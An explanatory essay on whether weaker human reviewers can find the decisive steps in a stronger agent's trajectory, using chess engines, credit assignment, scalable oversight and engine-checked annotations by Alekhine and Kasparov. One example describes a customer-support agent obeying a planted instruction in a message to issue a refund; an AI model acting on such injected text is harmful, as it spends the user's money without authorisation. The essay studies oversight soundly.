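# Can human reviewers identify the decisive steps when an agent outplays them?

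## Reviewing an agent that plays better than you

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking many actions in a row, such as the moves in a chess game or the commands, web searches and file edits needed to fix a piece of software. People who train or supervise agents often want to know which actions made the difference between success and failure, and one way to find out is to ask a person to review the record. If the person is better at the task than the agent, this is much like marking homework. In chess, programs have been better than people for about twenty years, and people still go through the programs' games and comment on the moves.

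Suppose a coach gives a strong club player the record of a game in which an engine (a chess program) beat a grandmaster, and allows a month to work out which move decided it. Around move 23 the engine put a knight on an odd-looking square, and at move 31 it won a pawn. The pawn win is easy to spot, but the grandmaster may already have been lost at move 25, or may still have been able to draw at move 35. To find out, the player has to work out where moves that nobody played would have led, and that analysis is only as good as the player's own chess. A month helps a good deal with lines that are merely long, but less when the player wrongly thinks White is fine at the end of a line.

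A trajectory is the full, ordered record of what an agent did on one task. A step is any part of the trajectory that someone can judge on its own, such as a chess move or, for an agent built on a language model, a command, a message or a sentence of reasoning. The reviewer (in chess, an annotator) is the person who reads and judges the trajectory. Roughly, a step is decisive if another available choice at that point would have changed the result.

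*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes the agent, which chooses the actions, from the harness, the surrounding software that runs the tools, stores the memory and handles retries. A reviewer of a failed software task may have to ask whether the agent chose badly or the harness lost something the agent needed. This complication doesn't arise in chess, where nothing comes between choosing a move and playing it.

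### One result for a whole task

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on how the task ended, the agent gets outcome feedback. This feedback takes little work to produce and is hard to dispute when the ending is easy to check, but it carries very little information about a long task. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, estimates that agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) before receiving a single pass or fail.

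Some common training methods then give every token in the attempt the same credit. If the agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and does dozens of things right afterwards, the right steps are penalized as much as the wrong one. Similarly, a blunder is rewarded if the agent goes on to win the game. Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as tasks get longer. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in testing as well as in training, with developers learning less from one final score the longer the task was.

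The obvious remedy is step-level feedback, or process supervision, which scores individual steps. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that Lightman and colleagues showed that in mathematics, supervising intermediate steps can beat supervising the outcome alone. A competent reader can check whether a line of algebra follows from the one before without knowing how the proof ends. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that the mathematical results favour step labels when steps have answers that someone can verify on the spot, which open-ended agent work often lacks. For example, whether an agent should have patched an old module or rewritten it depends on what came later.

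Step labels need not come from people. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that blends credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps, and sets the blend at each step by how improbable the agent's own output was there. Without any human judgments, it had the highest average success rates among the methods compared on two benchmarks, one of simulated household tasks and one of online shopping. The case for human review is strongest where automatic methods lack evidence. Zhang lists two such conditions among the difficulties of agent training: developers often cannot restore a situation exactly to try another action, and they often have no reliable way to check work in progress.

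Such a reviewer faces the problem that researchers call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues, in 2016, described it as the problem of making good use of limited human supervision. Bowman and colleagues, in 2022, described it as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The club player with a month to spare has enough time but lacks the ability. Developers of working agents are usually short of both. The 2026 paper found no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

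### Why chess is the test bed

A chess move is more like the software decision than the line of algebra, because its value depends on what follows. But in chess, unlike in software, someone can look up the answer, or something close to it.

How far above people engines stand is a matter of ratings. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them, with a draw counting as half a point. The usual formula for the expected score of player A against player B is

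E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, or 76 points from a hundred games. FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, prints the conversion as a table in its rating regulations, and ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* works through a lopsided case: a grandmaster with a rating of 2650 meets a player with 1900, which is roughly the strength of the club player above. The expected score for the grandmaster is 100 percent. (The formula gives 98.7.)

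TechSpot put the chess engine Stockfish's rating at around 3653 in March 2026, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history. By those numbers, the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is about as wide as the gap between a club player and a grandmaster. Nobody disputes that Stockfish is stronger, but the comparison is loose, because ratings are only meaningful within a pool of players who compete against one another, and engines mostly play other engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one chess variant and 3829 in another.

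Chess engines took about forty years to overtake the best human players. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, became the first to win a game in a human tournament, beating an amateur rated 1510. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Champions still drew matches against commercially available programs in 2002 and 2003. But in 2005 the engine Hydra beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. The last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005.

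Engines have kept improving against each other since. According to Chessdom, Stockfish 13 looked unbeatable in 2021 but within four years was close to 200 points behind the current version, and the Stockfish team reports a further gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18. When a researcher uses an engine to mark a human reviewer's work, the engine's assessment is therefore a very good estimate that a later engine may revise. A researcher can do better only in endings with a few pieces left, by consulting a tablebase, a complete computed solution that gives the true result of every legal move.

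Chess also has reviewers, since masters have been writing down their reasoning for well over a century. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) trace this tradition in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, starting with Wilhelm Steinitz, who in 1889 wanted players to judge a position by its likeness to others. Aron Nimzowitsch later gave positional ideas a vocabulary, and Alexander Kotov taught players to list candidate moves and examine each as a branch of a tree. People who read the logs of software agents have no tradition as settled as this.

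Chess is an imperfect comparison because reviewing a game can be easier or harder than reviewing a software agent's log. A chess reviewer sees the same board the player saw, under fixed rules, while an agent's log may leave out things that affected the result. But a strong engine's moves can depend on very deep calculation, while a software agent may fail simply by ignoring an error message, which a reviewer of modest skill could catch.

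### Four abilities in one question

Asking a club player which move decided a game combines four tasks. The first is noticing where something important happened. The player might see that the game changed character after about move 23 without knowing whether the knight move was brilliant or merely lucky. The second is judging whether the move was good or bad, and perhaps by how much. The third is naming a better move, which is harder still because a player can be sure that a move was a mistake and have no idea what to play instead. The fourth is explaining why, which a player can fail to do even after getting everything else right.

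These abilities are useful to a developer in different ways. A reviewer who can only notice critical moments can still direct an engine or a specialist to them. This is much of what the human does in a centaur, a team of one person and one engine. A reliable judgement can serve directly as a training label. A better step gives the agent an example to copy, and a correct explanation might carry over to tasks the reviewer has never seen.

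Reviewers can also make their most convincing mistakes when explaining an agent's moves. After the second game of the 1997 match, Kasparov thought he saw deep intelligence in some of Deep Blue's moves and suggested that human players had intervened during the game. IBM denied this and refused his request for the machine's log files, but published them later. If IBM's account is right, the strongest player in the world correctly noticed that the moves were remarkable but wrongly attributed them to human intervention.

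Research has covered the four abilities unevenly. Ciancarini and Pareschi sorted 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 by the stages of reasoning each examined, with many studies counting under several. Of these, 63 examined choosing a move, 43 assessing the situation, 40 weighing alternatives, 12 generating candidate moves and 9 explanation. None of the 38 studies with human players used the quality of people's explanations as a main measure. The stages describe a player choosing a move and fit a reviewer only loosely, but they suggest where to expect thin evidence. Ciancarini and Pareschi also warn that, even where evidence is plentiful, an engine can establish that a move was strong without showing how the player arrived at it. Similarly, a reviewer may mark the right move for a bad reason.

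### Two intuitions

Many people initially expect the club player to manage reasonably well, because recognising a good step is easier than finding it. Most of us can enjoy a chess combination we would never have found, and we can check a completed sudoku much faster than we can solve one. Whether this holds for agents matters a great deal. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, follows Christiano and colleagues in arguing that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger one further.

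The opposite view is that a reviewer must see what the player saw to judge a move. Nimzowitsch used the word prophylaxis for moves that stop the opponent's plan before it starts. When such a move works, the plan never appears on the board, so a reviewer who did not foresee it will find a quiet move with no visible effect. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from a more general form of this pessimism, that people can no longer reliably supervise systems that surpass human abilities. It still proposes using human supervision, but with weaker labels, because a specialist who cannot say which answer is right may be able to rule one out. There is also some evidence that oversight declines gradually. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games in 2025 and found that it succeeded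 less often as the supervised system grew stronger, whichever protocol they used. This is evidence about supervision in general, since success in those games did not depend on identifying the decisive step.

Kramnik's games against the machine supply an example for each side. In the second game of the 2006 match, in an even position, Kramnik overlooked a threat of mate in one move. A beginner could mark the decisive step in that game. In the sixth game of the 2002 match Kramnik resigned, believing the position lost, and later analysis by people and computers indicated that the program probably could not have forced a win. If that is right, the decisive step was the resignation, and a world champion who had just spent hours on the position did not see it. (Both are a human's mistakes. Saying which of the engine's own moves were good is a different exercise, and probably a harder one.)

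The two games differ in how much the reviewer has to check. To verify a mate in one, the reviewer only has to confirm that one move leaves the king no escape. To verify that a quiet move wins, the reviewer needs an answer to every reply, then to every reply after that. With about thirty legal moves in a position, three successive replies by the opponent produce 27,000 lines (30 × 30 × 30), even if the winning side needs only one answer each time. Strong players dismiss most replies at a glance, and a weaker reviewer has to do the same but will sometimes dismiss an important one.

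## What makes a step decisive

A step is decisive if another available choice would have changed the result, which depends on who makes the choices that follow. Suppose a club player makes a mistake at move 23 and a coach takes the move back. The player may still lose at move 30, while an engine that took over at move 23 would not. An exact definition therefore has to name the player or program that makes all the choices after the step. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a rule for choosing actions a policy, so the rule this player or program follows is the continuation policy.

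### Value and advantage

Let s be a state (in chess, a position), a a step that someone could take there, and π the continuation policy. Score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Then

V(s) = the expected outcome if π makes every choice from s onwards

Q(s,a) = the expected outcome if the next step is a and π makes every choice after it

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V is the value of the state, Q is the action value of the step, and A is the step's advantage. V is also the average of Q over the steps that π might take, weighted by how often π takes each one. In a two-player game, all three also depend on the opponent's policy.

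In some positions, one move wins and every other move draws. If a club player finds the winning move one time in five, the position is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 to that player. The winning move then has an advantage of +0.4, and any other move −0.1. For an engine that always finds the winning move, the position is worth 1, so the winning move has an advantage of 0 and any other move −0.5. Whether the winning move counts as a gain therefore depends on which player is used as the standard.

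*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) applies these quantities to the steps of a language model's solution to a mathematics problem, and explains why we should judge steps by A and not Q. In its example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising state, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. The first step still has the higher Q because it started from a better state. In chess, ranking by Q would put a sloppy move in a winning position above a fine defensive move in a bad one.

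Advantage is only one candidate measure. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists nine common measures of an action's influence on an outcome and notes that researchers use the word "credit" for such measures without defining it formally.

### Three definitions, three answers

In the following invented game, the position at move 18 is a draw with best play, but White goes on to lose. The last column gives White's estimated winning chances out of 100, counting a draw as half a win.

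| Move | What happens | True result afterwards | White's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, White | weakens the king's defences | Black wins | 50 → 39 |
| 21, Black | misses the attack | draw | 39 → 48 |
| 30, White | trades into a lost ending | Black wins | 48 → 36 |
| 36, White | loses a rook | Black wins | 36 → 8 |

The decisive step can be defined as the last move that changed the result under perfect play (move 30), the move that caused the largest drop in estimated winning chances (move 36), or the earliest move whose correction turns failure into success. Under the third definition, it is move 18 if a draw counts as success and White plays correctly from then on.

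The first definition is the clearest, since the true result of a chess position can only be a win, a draw or a loss. But it can be applied with certainty only by using a tablebase, and it ignores difficulty. By this standard, losing the rook at move 36 was not decisive, because White was already losing. Most players would still say it decided the game, since until then Black might have made another mistake.

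### Measuring a drop in winning chances

The second definition needs an estimate of winning chances, which engines don't traditionally report. They score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. As Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out, a centipawn score is not a probability, and converting it to an expected score takes a curve that differs from engine to engine. The free chess website Lichess uses this one, where c is Stockfish's score in centipawns:

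Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1)

A level position (c = 0) gives 50. A player who loses 100 centipawns from there falls to 40.9, a drop of about 9 points. From +1000, where the player is ahead by the equivalent of ten pawns, the same loss takes the player from 97.5 to 96.5, a drop of about 1 point. A reviewer who ranked mistakes by centipawns would treat these two as equal.

How large a drop must be to count is a matter of convention. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, a study of chess commentary by language models, use the Lichess curve and call a move good if it loses up to 10 points, an inaccuracy up to 20, a mistake up to 30 and a blunder beyond that. Losing 300 centipawns from a level position lowers the score by 25 points, which they class as a mistake but Lichess describes as a major blunder. They excluded 60 of their 325 positions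 because the move was an inaccuracy. They write that human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves, often for sound practical reasons.

The curve also depends on whose games it is fitted to. Lichess used games among players rated 2300. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post on the same site, argues that this understates how reliably grandmasters win from good positions in slow games. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, the slope of the curve changes with the players' rating. The curve is steeper still for engines. Stockfish's developers scale its scores so that +1.00 means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong copy of itself. A post in the forum thread *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* gives the model's prediction at that score as 49.7 percent wins, 50.3 percent draws and no losses, an expected score of about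 75 percent. The Lichess formula gives 59 percent. A slip from +1.00 to level therefore lowers the expected score by about 9 percentage points among strong human players and about 25 between engines.

Chess.com, another chess website, has also moved from raw engine scores to a model of "expected points". Its help text, quoted in the forum thread *Playing with computer*, raises the question of whether a drop from +2 to +1 matters more than a drop from +0.7 to 0. On the Lichess curve, the first drop is 8.5 points and the second is 6.4, but a curve for different players could reverse the order.

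### Correcting a failure

People who study the logs of language-model agents mostly use the third definition. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave the version that later work builds on. A mistake in a failed trajectory is a decisive error if the task succeeds when the mistaken action is replaced with a correct one, everything before it is left unchanged, and everything after it is adjusted to be correct as well. If a trajectory contains several decisive errors, the earliest is the one to name.

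Because later actions are adjusted too, the rule selects the first mistake, however harmless. If someone corrects everything that follows, fixing any mistake will lead to success, as long as the task was still winnable at that point. If White had made a trivial slip at move 12 of the invented game, the rule would have selected move 12.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) avoids this by having the same agents continue after the correction, with all their usual faults. *HPFA* (2026) also regenerates the later steps, and treats the first repairable step as the cause of any later ones. That is reasonable when one error leads to the next, but it would be wrong in the invented game, where Black let the game return to a draw at move 21 and White's error at move 30 was a new one.

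Another rule picks the latest chance to change the result rather than the earliest. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent many times from a chosen step, letting it decide again there, and measures how often the result changes. But the agent then also decides again at every later step, so an innocent early step can look influential because the agent gets a second try at the step that mattered. Shah therefore picks the last step at which deciding again still rescues the task. Suppose a customer-support agent reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund command carries out a decision the agent has already made, so the rule picks the decision. In the invented game, it would pick move 30 or, if Black were likely to go wrong again, move 36.

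Some papers combine criteria that can pick out different steps. *CORRECT* (2025) describes decisive errors as those that make success impossible, but formally defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction brings success. Move 18 does not fit the first description, because success was still possible afterward and White did get the draw back. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts either the point where the error entered or the point where someone responsible for stopping it permanently missed the chance. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) treats the earliest critical error as the correct answer, but its method picks the step with the steepest drop in reward.

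How a cause is defined also affects who gets the blame. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) simulated groups of agents making decisions in sequence and found that the agents' shares of responsibility changed with the formal definition of a cause.

A reviewer who names move 30 in the invented game is right when judged by a tablebase, but wrong when judged by a graph of winning chances or by the rule for agent logs. Whether a reviewer is wrong therefore depends on the definition of a decisive step, and two studies that use different definitions could report very different error rates for equally good reviewers.

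### Who plays on

The continuation policy can change the answer even when everyone uses the same definition. Suppose White can trade queens at move 20, after which anyone would draw, or sacrifice a piece. After the sacrifice there is one winning move, and everything else loses:

- Move 20, trade queens: 0.5
- Move 20, sacrifice
  - Move 21, the only winning move: 1
  - Move 21, any other move: 0

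White sacrifices at move 20, misses the winning move that follows and loses. An engine in White's place would always sacrifice and find the winning move. A club player would sacrifice half the time and, after sacrificing, would find the winning move one time in ten.

| | Engine plays on | Club player plays on |
|---|---|---|
| Value before move 20 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Advantage of the sacrifice | 0 | −0.2 |
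| Value before move 21 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Advantage of the losing move | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The largest drop comes at move 21 if the engine plays on, but at move 20 if the club player does, because the sacrifice led to a position the club player would lose nine times out of ten. The sacrifice is the better choice for anyone who would find the follow-up more than half the time.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in real games. Each team paired a strong program with a weak one, and a coin flip before each move decided which would play it. The weak partner was Maia, which imitates human players, in this case those at about the 20th percentile of an online site. One strong program, which looked two half-moves ahead and allowed for Maia's likely errors, took 66 percent of the points against a team led by Leela, a superhuman engine. Playing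 alone against Leela in ordinary chess, the same program took 14 percent. Leela's moves were better if Leela played on, but they could leave Maia in positions where a good move existed and Maia couldn't find it. All the partners were programs, but the paper notes that people who copy engine moves into their own games run into the same trouble.

*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) gives a rough model of how quickly a line becomes harder to find as it gets longer. In the model, a player chooses the best move with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀)), where Δ is the gap in centipawns between the best and second-best moves. Δ₀ represents the player's level and is 10 for an expert, 50 for an intermediate player and 100 for a beginner. The probability of finding a whole line is the product of the probabilities for its moves. If the gap is 50 centipawns at each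 of eight half-moves, the expert finds the line about 95 percent of the time, the intermediate player 8 percent and the beginner 2 percent. An engine would give the position the same score for all three players. Barthelemy chose the Δ₀ values as orders of magnitude, so the percentages are illustrative.

Having the strongest available player continue from each step works fairly well in chess, because an equally strong opponent punishes every mistake, but a mathematics problem has no opponent. Setlur and colleagues show that a very capable model can finish the solution from a bad step as easily as from a good one, so both steps get an advantage of about 0. A very weak model fails from both, which is equally uninformative. They get the most useful scores from a model between these extremes, which can even be weaker than the model whose steps are being judged.

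The natural policy to assume when reviewing a stronger agent is the agent's own, since the agent was going to play the next move too, but a weaker reviewer can't play it out. A club player who imagines playing on after an engine's sacrifice will see a position they would lose nine times in ten, and may mark a winning move as a mistake. Judging the move by the club player's own chances would be right if the player had to take over from the engine, as can happen when a person and an engine share a game.

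### Trajectories without a decisive step

In some failures, several steps were each enough to make the agent fail. Suppose an agent has to report a company's sales for 2024, opens the 2023 accounts by mistake, and later misreads thousands as millions. If someone corrects one error and the agent carries on and repeats the other, the answer is still wrong, so no single correction rescues the task. *Who Broke the System?* allows for this by naming a decisive step only when at least one single correction would have worked. A reviewer who answers "none" for such a log would be right, but many labelling schemes don't offer that answer.

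In other failures, a step matters only because of a later one. White pushes a pawn in front of the king at move 15. This is harmless while a bishop guards the squares behind the pawn, but White trades off that bishop at move 28. Undoing either move saves the game. The pawn push is decisive under an earliest-step rule, and the trade is decisive under a latest-step rule. Shah points out that testing one step at a time goes wrong here in two ways. If the other step stays bad, each step looks fully responsible, so the blame adds up to about twice the failure. If the agent makes the other decision afresh, the failure will often disappear even when the tested step isn't corrected, so each step looks nearly irrelevant.

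Shah's remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages how much each fix adds over every order in which someone could fix the steps. In a simulated task that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an unrelated third step about 0. This divides the blame fairly but doesn't show how many of the errors need fixing. Two errors that were each sufficient to lose would also get half each, but the developer would have to fix both, whereas fixing one is enough in the pawn-and-bishop case.

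In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count every step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, was never corrected later, and contributed to the failure. They don't look for a single step, partly because failures often come from several errors together. Annotators also usually can't check whether a correction would have worked, because they have no ideal replacement action to insert and no way to rerun the task from that point. The new definition is easier to apply, but someone still has to decide what "contributed" means.

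Finally, a player can lose without any noticeable mistake. Imagine 20 moves that each lower White's winning chances by 2 percentage points, from 50% to 10% in total. All 20 count as good moves under the thresholds that Hebbar and colleagues use, and correcting any one of them would only raise White's final chances to about 12%. But if the game began from a drawn position and White lost, some White move must have turned a draw into a loss, and that move is decisive under the first definition. A perfect tablebase could identify it, but it may have looked no different from the others to any human or engine, so it would be strange to blame a reviewer for missing it.

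For such games, a total is more informative than a single step. In *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, Ismail (2022) adds up the expected points that a player's moves gave away over a whole game. A total of 1.0 is equivalent to losing one game from a winning position. In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen averaged 0.41 and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion, averaged 1.3. Ismail criticises the usual assumption in engine analysis that the engine plays both sides from then on, but these totals also rely on it.

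### When the agent wins

All the rules for agent logs start from a failure. *ReCast* (2026), for example, defines the root cause only for a failed trajectory, as the earliest step whose correction makes a fresh run succeed. Reversing the rule, so that a step in a successful trajectory is decisive if a different choice would have led to failure, would make almost every step decisive. The winner of a chess game could have given away the queen at nearly any point, and an agent working on a software task could have deleted the project. To judge a good step, the reviewer therefore has to decide which worse step to compare it with. The choice is narrower for a mistake, because the alternative has to be a correct step.

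One option is to compare the best action with the second-best. The difference in value between them, which researchers call the action gap, is large when only one move wins and zero when several do. Using this gap guards against crediting moves that were correct but unnecessary. The credit-assignment survey describes a task in which the first action settles the outcome, so every later action is optimal but makes no difference. However, the gap can also be large for an obvious move, such as recapturing a queen, which no one would call the reason for the win.

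A winning agent's moves earn no credit when measured against perfect play. Lichess writes that from an engine's standpoint "good moves don't exist". A player with a winning move available was already winning, so a move can only preserve the winning chances or reduce them. If an engine beats a grandmaster from a drawn position, the last move to change the result under perfect play was therefore one of the grandmaster's. A software task has no opponent to make that mistake, and a flawless run has an advantage of 0 at every step.

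A good move earns credit only when it is compared with the play of someone who might have missed it, such as the club player who found the winning move one time in five. This is roughly what people mean by a "brilliant" move. The label comes from people and websites, since Stockfish outputs only evaluations and its top move. Two reviewers of different strength can therefore disagree about which of an agent's moves won the game, even if both read the position correctly.

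A judge weaker than the agent can also record gains that did not occur. When Ismail computed the same totals for games between engines, with other engines as judges, some were negative. The best version of Stockfish averaged −0.29. A perfect judge could never produce a negative total, because no move can improve on the true value of a position. Ismail takes the negative totals as a sign that the engines were stronger than their judges. The judge underrated a position, the engine played a move the judge had undervalued, and the judge counted the correction of its own error as a gain for the engine. Similarly, a club player who says that the engine's odd knight move turned the game around may only have noticed at that move that the engine was winning.

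## Human chess annotators checked against engines

For most of chess history, only another annotator could check an annotator's verdict. Since engines became strong enough, players have used them to check some of the most admired chess books. Grandmasters and world champions wrote most of these books, and they could spend weeks on a game. They had as much time as the club player in the opening example and far more ability, so their mistakes are ones that human reviewers make even in near-ideal conditions.

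Chess annotators mark moves with symbols that range from "!!" for a brilliant move to "??" for a blunder. They support these marks with variations, which are lines of play that could have happened but didn't. If a variation contains an error, the mark it supports may be wrong too.

### Alekhine on New York 1924

Alexander Alekhine played in the New York tournament of 1924, wrote the book about it and became world champion in 1927. In *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements*, the chess writer Taylor Kingston checked the games and notes with Rybka 3, a leading engine of the late 2000s, ignoring differences of about half a pawn. The corrections cover missed tactics, missed chances to save or win a game, moves that Alekhine wrongly called good or bad, and misjudged positions. Kingston also lists some improvements where Alekhine had made no real mistake. Because engines of that time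 were less reliable in endings, Kingston consulted the endgame specialist Stephen Dowd and used a tablebase for positions with six pieces or fewer.

Kingston found that Alekhine's notes needed comment in about two-thirds of the tournament's 110 games, but that his judgement was right much more often than wrong. The notes to one game contain many separate judgements, and a single error is enough to count the game among those two-thirds.

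Some of the errors were serious. In one note Alekhine recommended that Black capture a rook, which lets White force a quick checkmate. In another he called a line an immediate draw, although Black could win a piece by pushing a pawn. Kingston doubts that Alekhine would have made such mistakes at the board. He points to the limits of endurance and attention, as many of the errors come near the end of a long variation. Lack of time is not a good explanation, since Alekhine had few engagements between the end of the tournament in April and the following February. By the same kind of check, Alekhine was about as accurate as most other great annotators, and only Mikhail Botvinnik and Bobby Fischer were markedly better.

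The game between Savielly Tartakower and Efim Bogoljubow directly tests whether an annotator can identify the decisive step. Alekhine was sure that Bogoljubow, playing Black, lost the game with 46...Rg1 (moving his rook to the square g1 on move 46). Rybka's analysis put the fatal error five moves later, when each side had a king and a rook, with four pawns for White and three for Black. Bogoljubow moved his rook one square sideways, to f1. He could apparently have drawn by moving it one square further, to e1, which Alekhine never considered.

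If Kingston is right, the game was still a draw after 46...Rg1, so the move Alekhine blamed did not change the result under perfect play. Kingston writes only that the alternative "seems to hold". That caution is sensible, because the position has eleven pieces, too many for the tablebase, and today's engines are much stronger than Rybka 3. An annotator who overlooks a late chance to save the game can easily blame the wrong move, because they will believe the game was already lost and look for the fatal move too early.

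### Korchnoi against Karpov, 1978

The same thing happened on a larger scale with a much more famous game. In 1978 Anatoly Karpov defended the world championship against Viktor Korchnoi in a match played to six wins. Karpov was leading by four wins to one when Korchnoi, playing White, won the 21st game. Grandmasters analysed it for decades. In November 2025 Charles Sullivan collected their verdicts in ChessBase's *Riddle* (2025) and invited readers to find Black's final critical error. ChessBase's *Answers* (2025) gave the solution twelve days later.

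At move 24 the position was about level. Both sides had a queen, a rook and pawns, and White also had a knight and Black a bishop. Karpov, playing Black, moved his queen to the middle of the board when he could have retreated his bishop. By move 36 the queens were gone, and Black's rook, bishop and king had to stop a white pawn that was three steps from becoming a queen.

The annotators included Jan Timman, Mark Dvoretsky, Bent Larsen, Alex Fishbein and the former world champion Garry Kasparov. The table lists some of the moves they argued about, including moves they suggested but nobody played.

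| Move | What annotators thought | Published answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24, Black moves the queen to the centre | Most condemned it; Kasparov called it the likely losing error; Timman defended it | Black can still draw |
| 31, White pushes the far-advanced pawn at once | Larsen suggested it and many thought it probably won; Fishbein thought it drew | Draw |
| 35, White gives check with the rook | Dvoretsky thought it was the best move | Computers find no win |
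| 38, Black moves the rook to b4 | Early commentators saw good drawing chances; Kasparov and Fishbein thought White still won | White wins |
| 48, White moves the rook to d5 or captures a pawn (in a side variation) | Timman chose the rook move; Dvoretsky and Kasparov chose the capture | The rook move wins; the capture only draws |

Karpov lost the game on move 36 by putting his bishop on d6. Moving his king to e6 would have held the draw. Hans Renette and Tibor Karolyi identified the mistake in a book published in 2024, 46 years after the game. In a 2021 edition of his book, Kasparov had placed it twelve moves too early. Some commentators still saw drawing chances at move 38, when the game was already lost.

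The annotators judged many positions correctly. Timman was right on both points in the table, Kasparov was right about move 38, and Fishbein was right about moves 31 and 38. Fishbein was also right that Black could have drawn by capturing a pawn at move 30. But to locate the decisive step, an annotator has to find the exact move where the true result changed, and one wrong verdict on a nearby position can put their answer off by ten moves.

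There was also little to notice. Most decisive endings result from a gross blunder, as ChessBase points out, but this one did not. After the king move, Black draws only by finding a series of "only-moves", where every alternative loses. Sullivan suspected that a human playing Black without a computer would lose to a computer about 90 percent of the time. If so, by playing the bishop move instead, Karpov gave up 0.5 points if both sides played perfectly, but only about 0.05 if a human played Black against a computer. Against Korchnoi, who was also human, the true loss was presumably somewhere in between.

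Fishbein thought that Korchnoi made many unusual decisions in the ending and no mistakes. Measured against perfect play, even these moves earn no credit.

### When the engine's answer needed checking

The readers' comments under the ChessBase puzzle include an example of engine misuse. Within a day of the puzzle's appearance, Alberto Oggero, an engine enthusiast rated about 1800, suggested that the king move might draw. Karsten Müller, a grandmaster and endgame expert, replied that it seemed to hold. Sullivan then posted a line of eleven moves for White after the king move, ending in a position that Stockfish 17.1 evaluated as winning for White, and asked where Black could have done better. Three days later Oggero changed his mind and wrote that White always wins. Müller objected, citing Renette and Karolyi, and the published answer supported his view.

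Either Black could have improved somewhere in Sullivan's line or Stockfish had misevaluated the final position. The first seems more likely, since Sullivan was asking for such an improvement. The line covered only one of Black's possible defences, so a person could draw the wrong conclusion about its first position even if the engine was right about its last.

An engine's verdict can also depend on how long it runs. Stockfish needed a couple of minutes to score one of the bishop retreats at move 24 as equal, so a reviewer who stopped it after ten seconds might have reached a different verdict. Oggero reported that in another position engines gave White a clear advantage without showing how to win. He judged that Black could draw in practice, but the published answer has Black losing.

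An engine's evaluation is therefore weaker evidence in a complicated ending than in most other positions, though this doesn't make the human annotators more reliable than the engine. The final answer also comes from engine-assisted analysis, not a tablebase, so a later check could still change it.

### Annotating by result

Many of these errors look like honest miscalculations, but annotators also know who won, and that can affect their verdict before they calculate anything. The chess historian Edward Winter calls this "annotating by result", where the winner's moves all look purposeful and the loser seems doomed from the start.

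Winter's clearest example comes from Pablo Morán's book about Alekhine. In a game from 1944, Alekhine, playing White, advanced the queen's pawn two squares on move 7. The book gives the move an exclamation mark and explains how it exploits Black's unusual move order. Sixteen pages later, the same position appears in a game from 1945 in which Alekhine has Black, and the book criticises White for the same pawn advance and recommends another move. Alekhine won the first game and drew the second, so the annotations may have depended on who played the move as much as on the result. The contradiction remained in the 1989 English edition.

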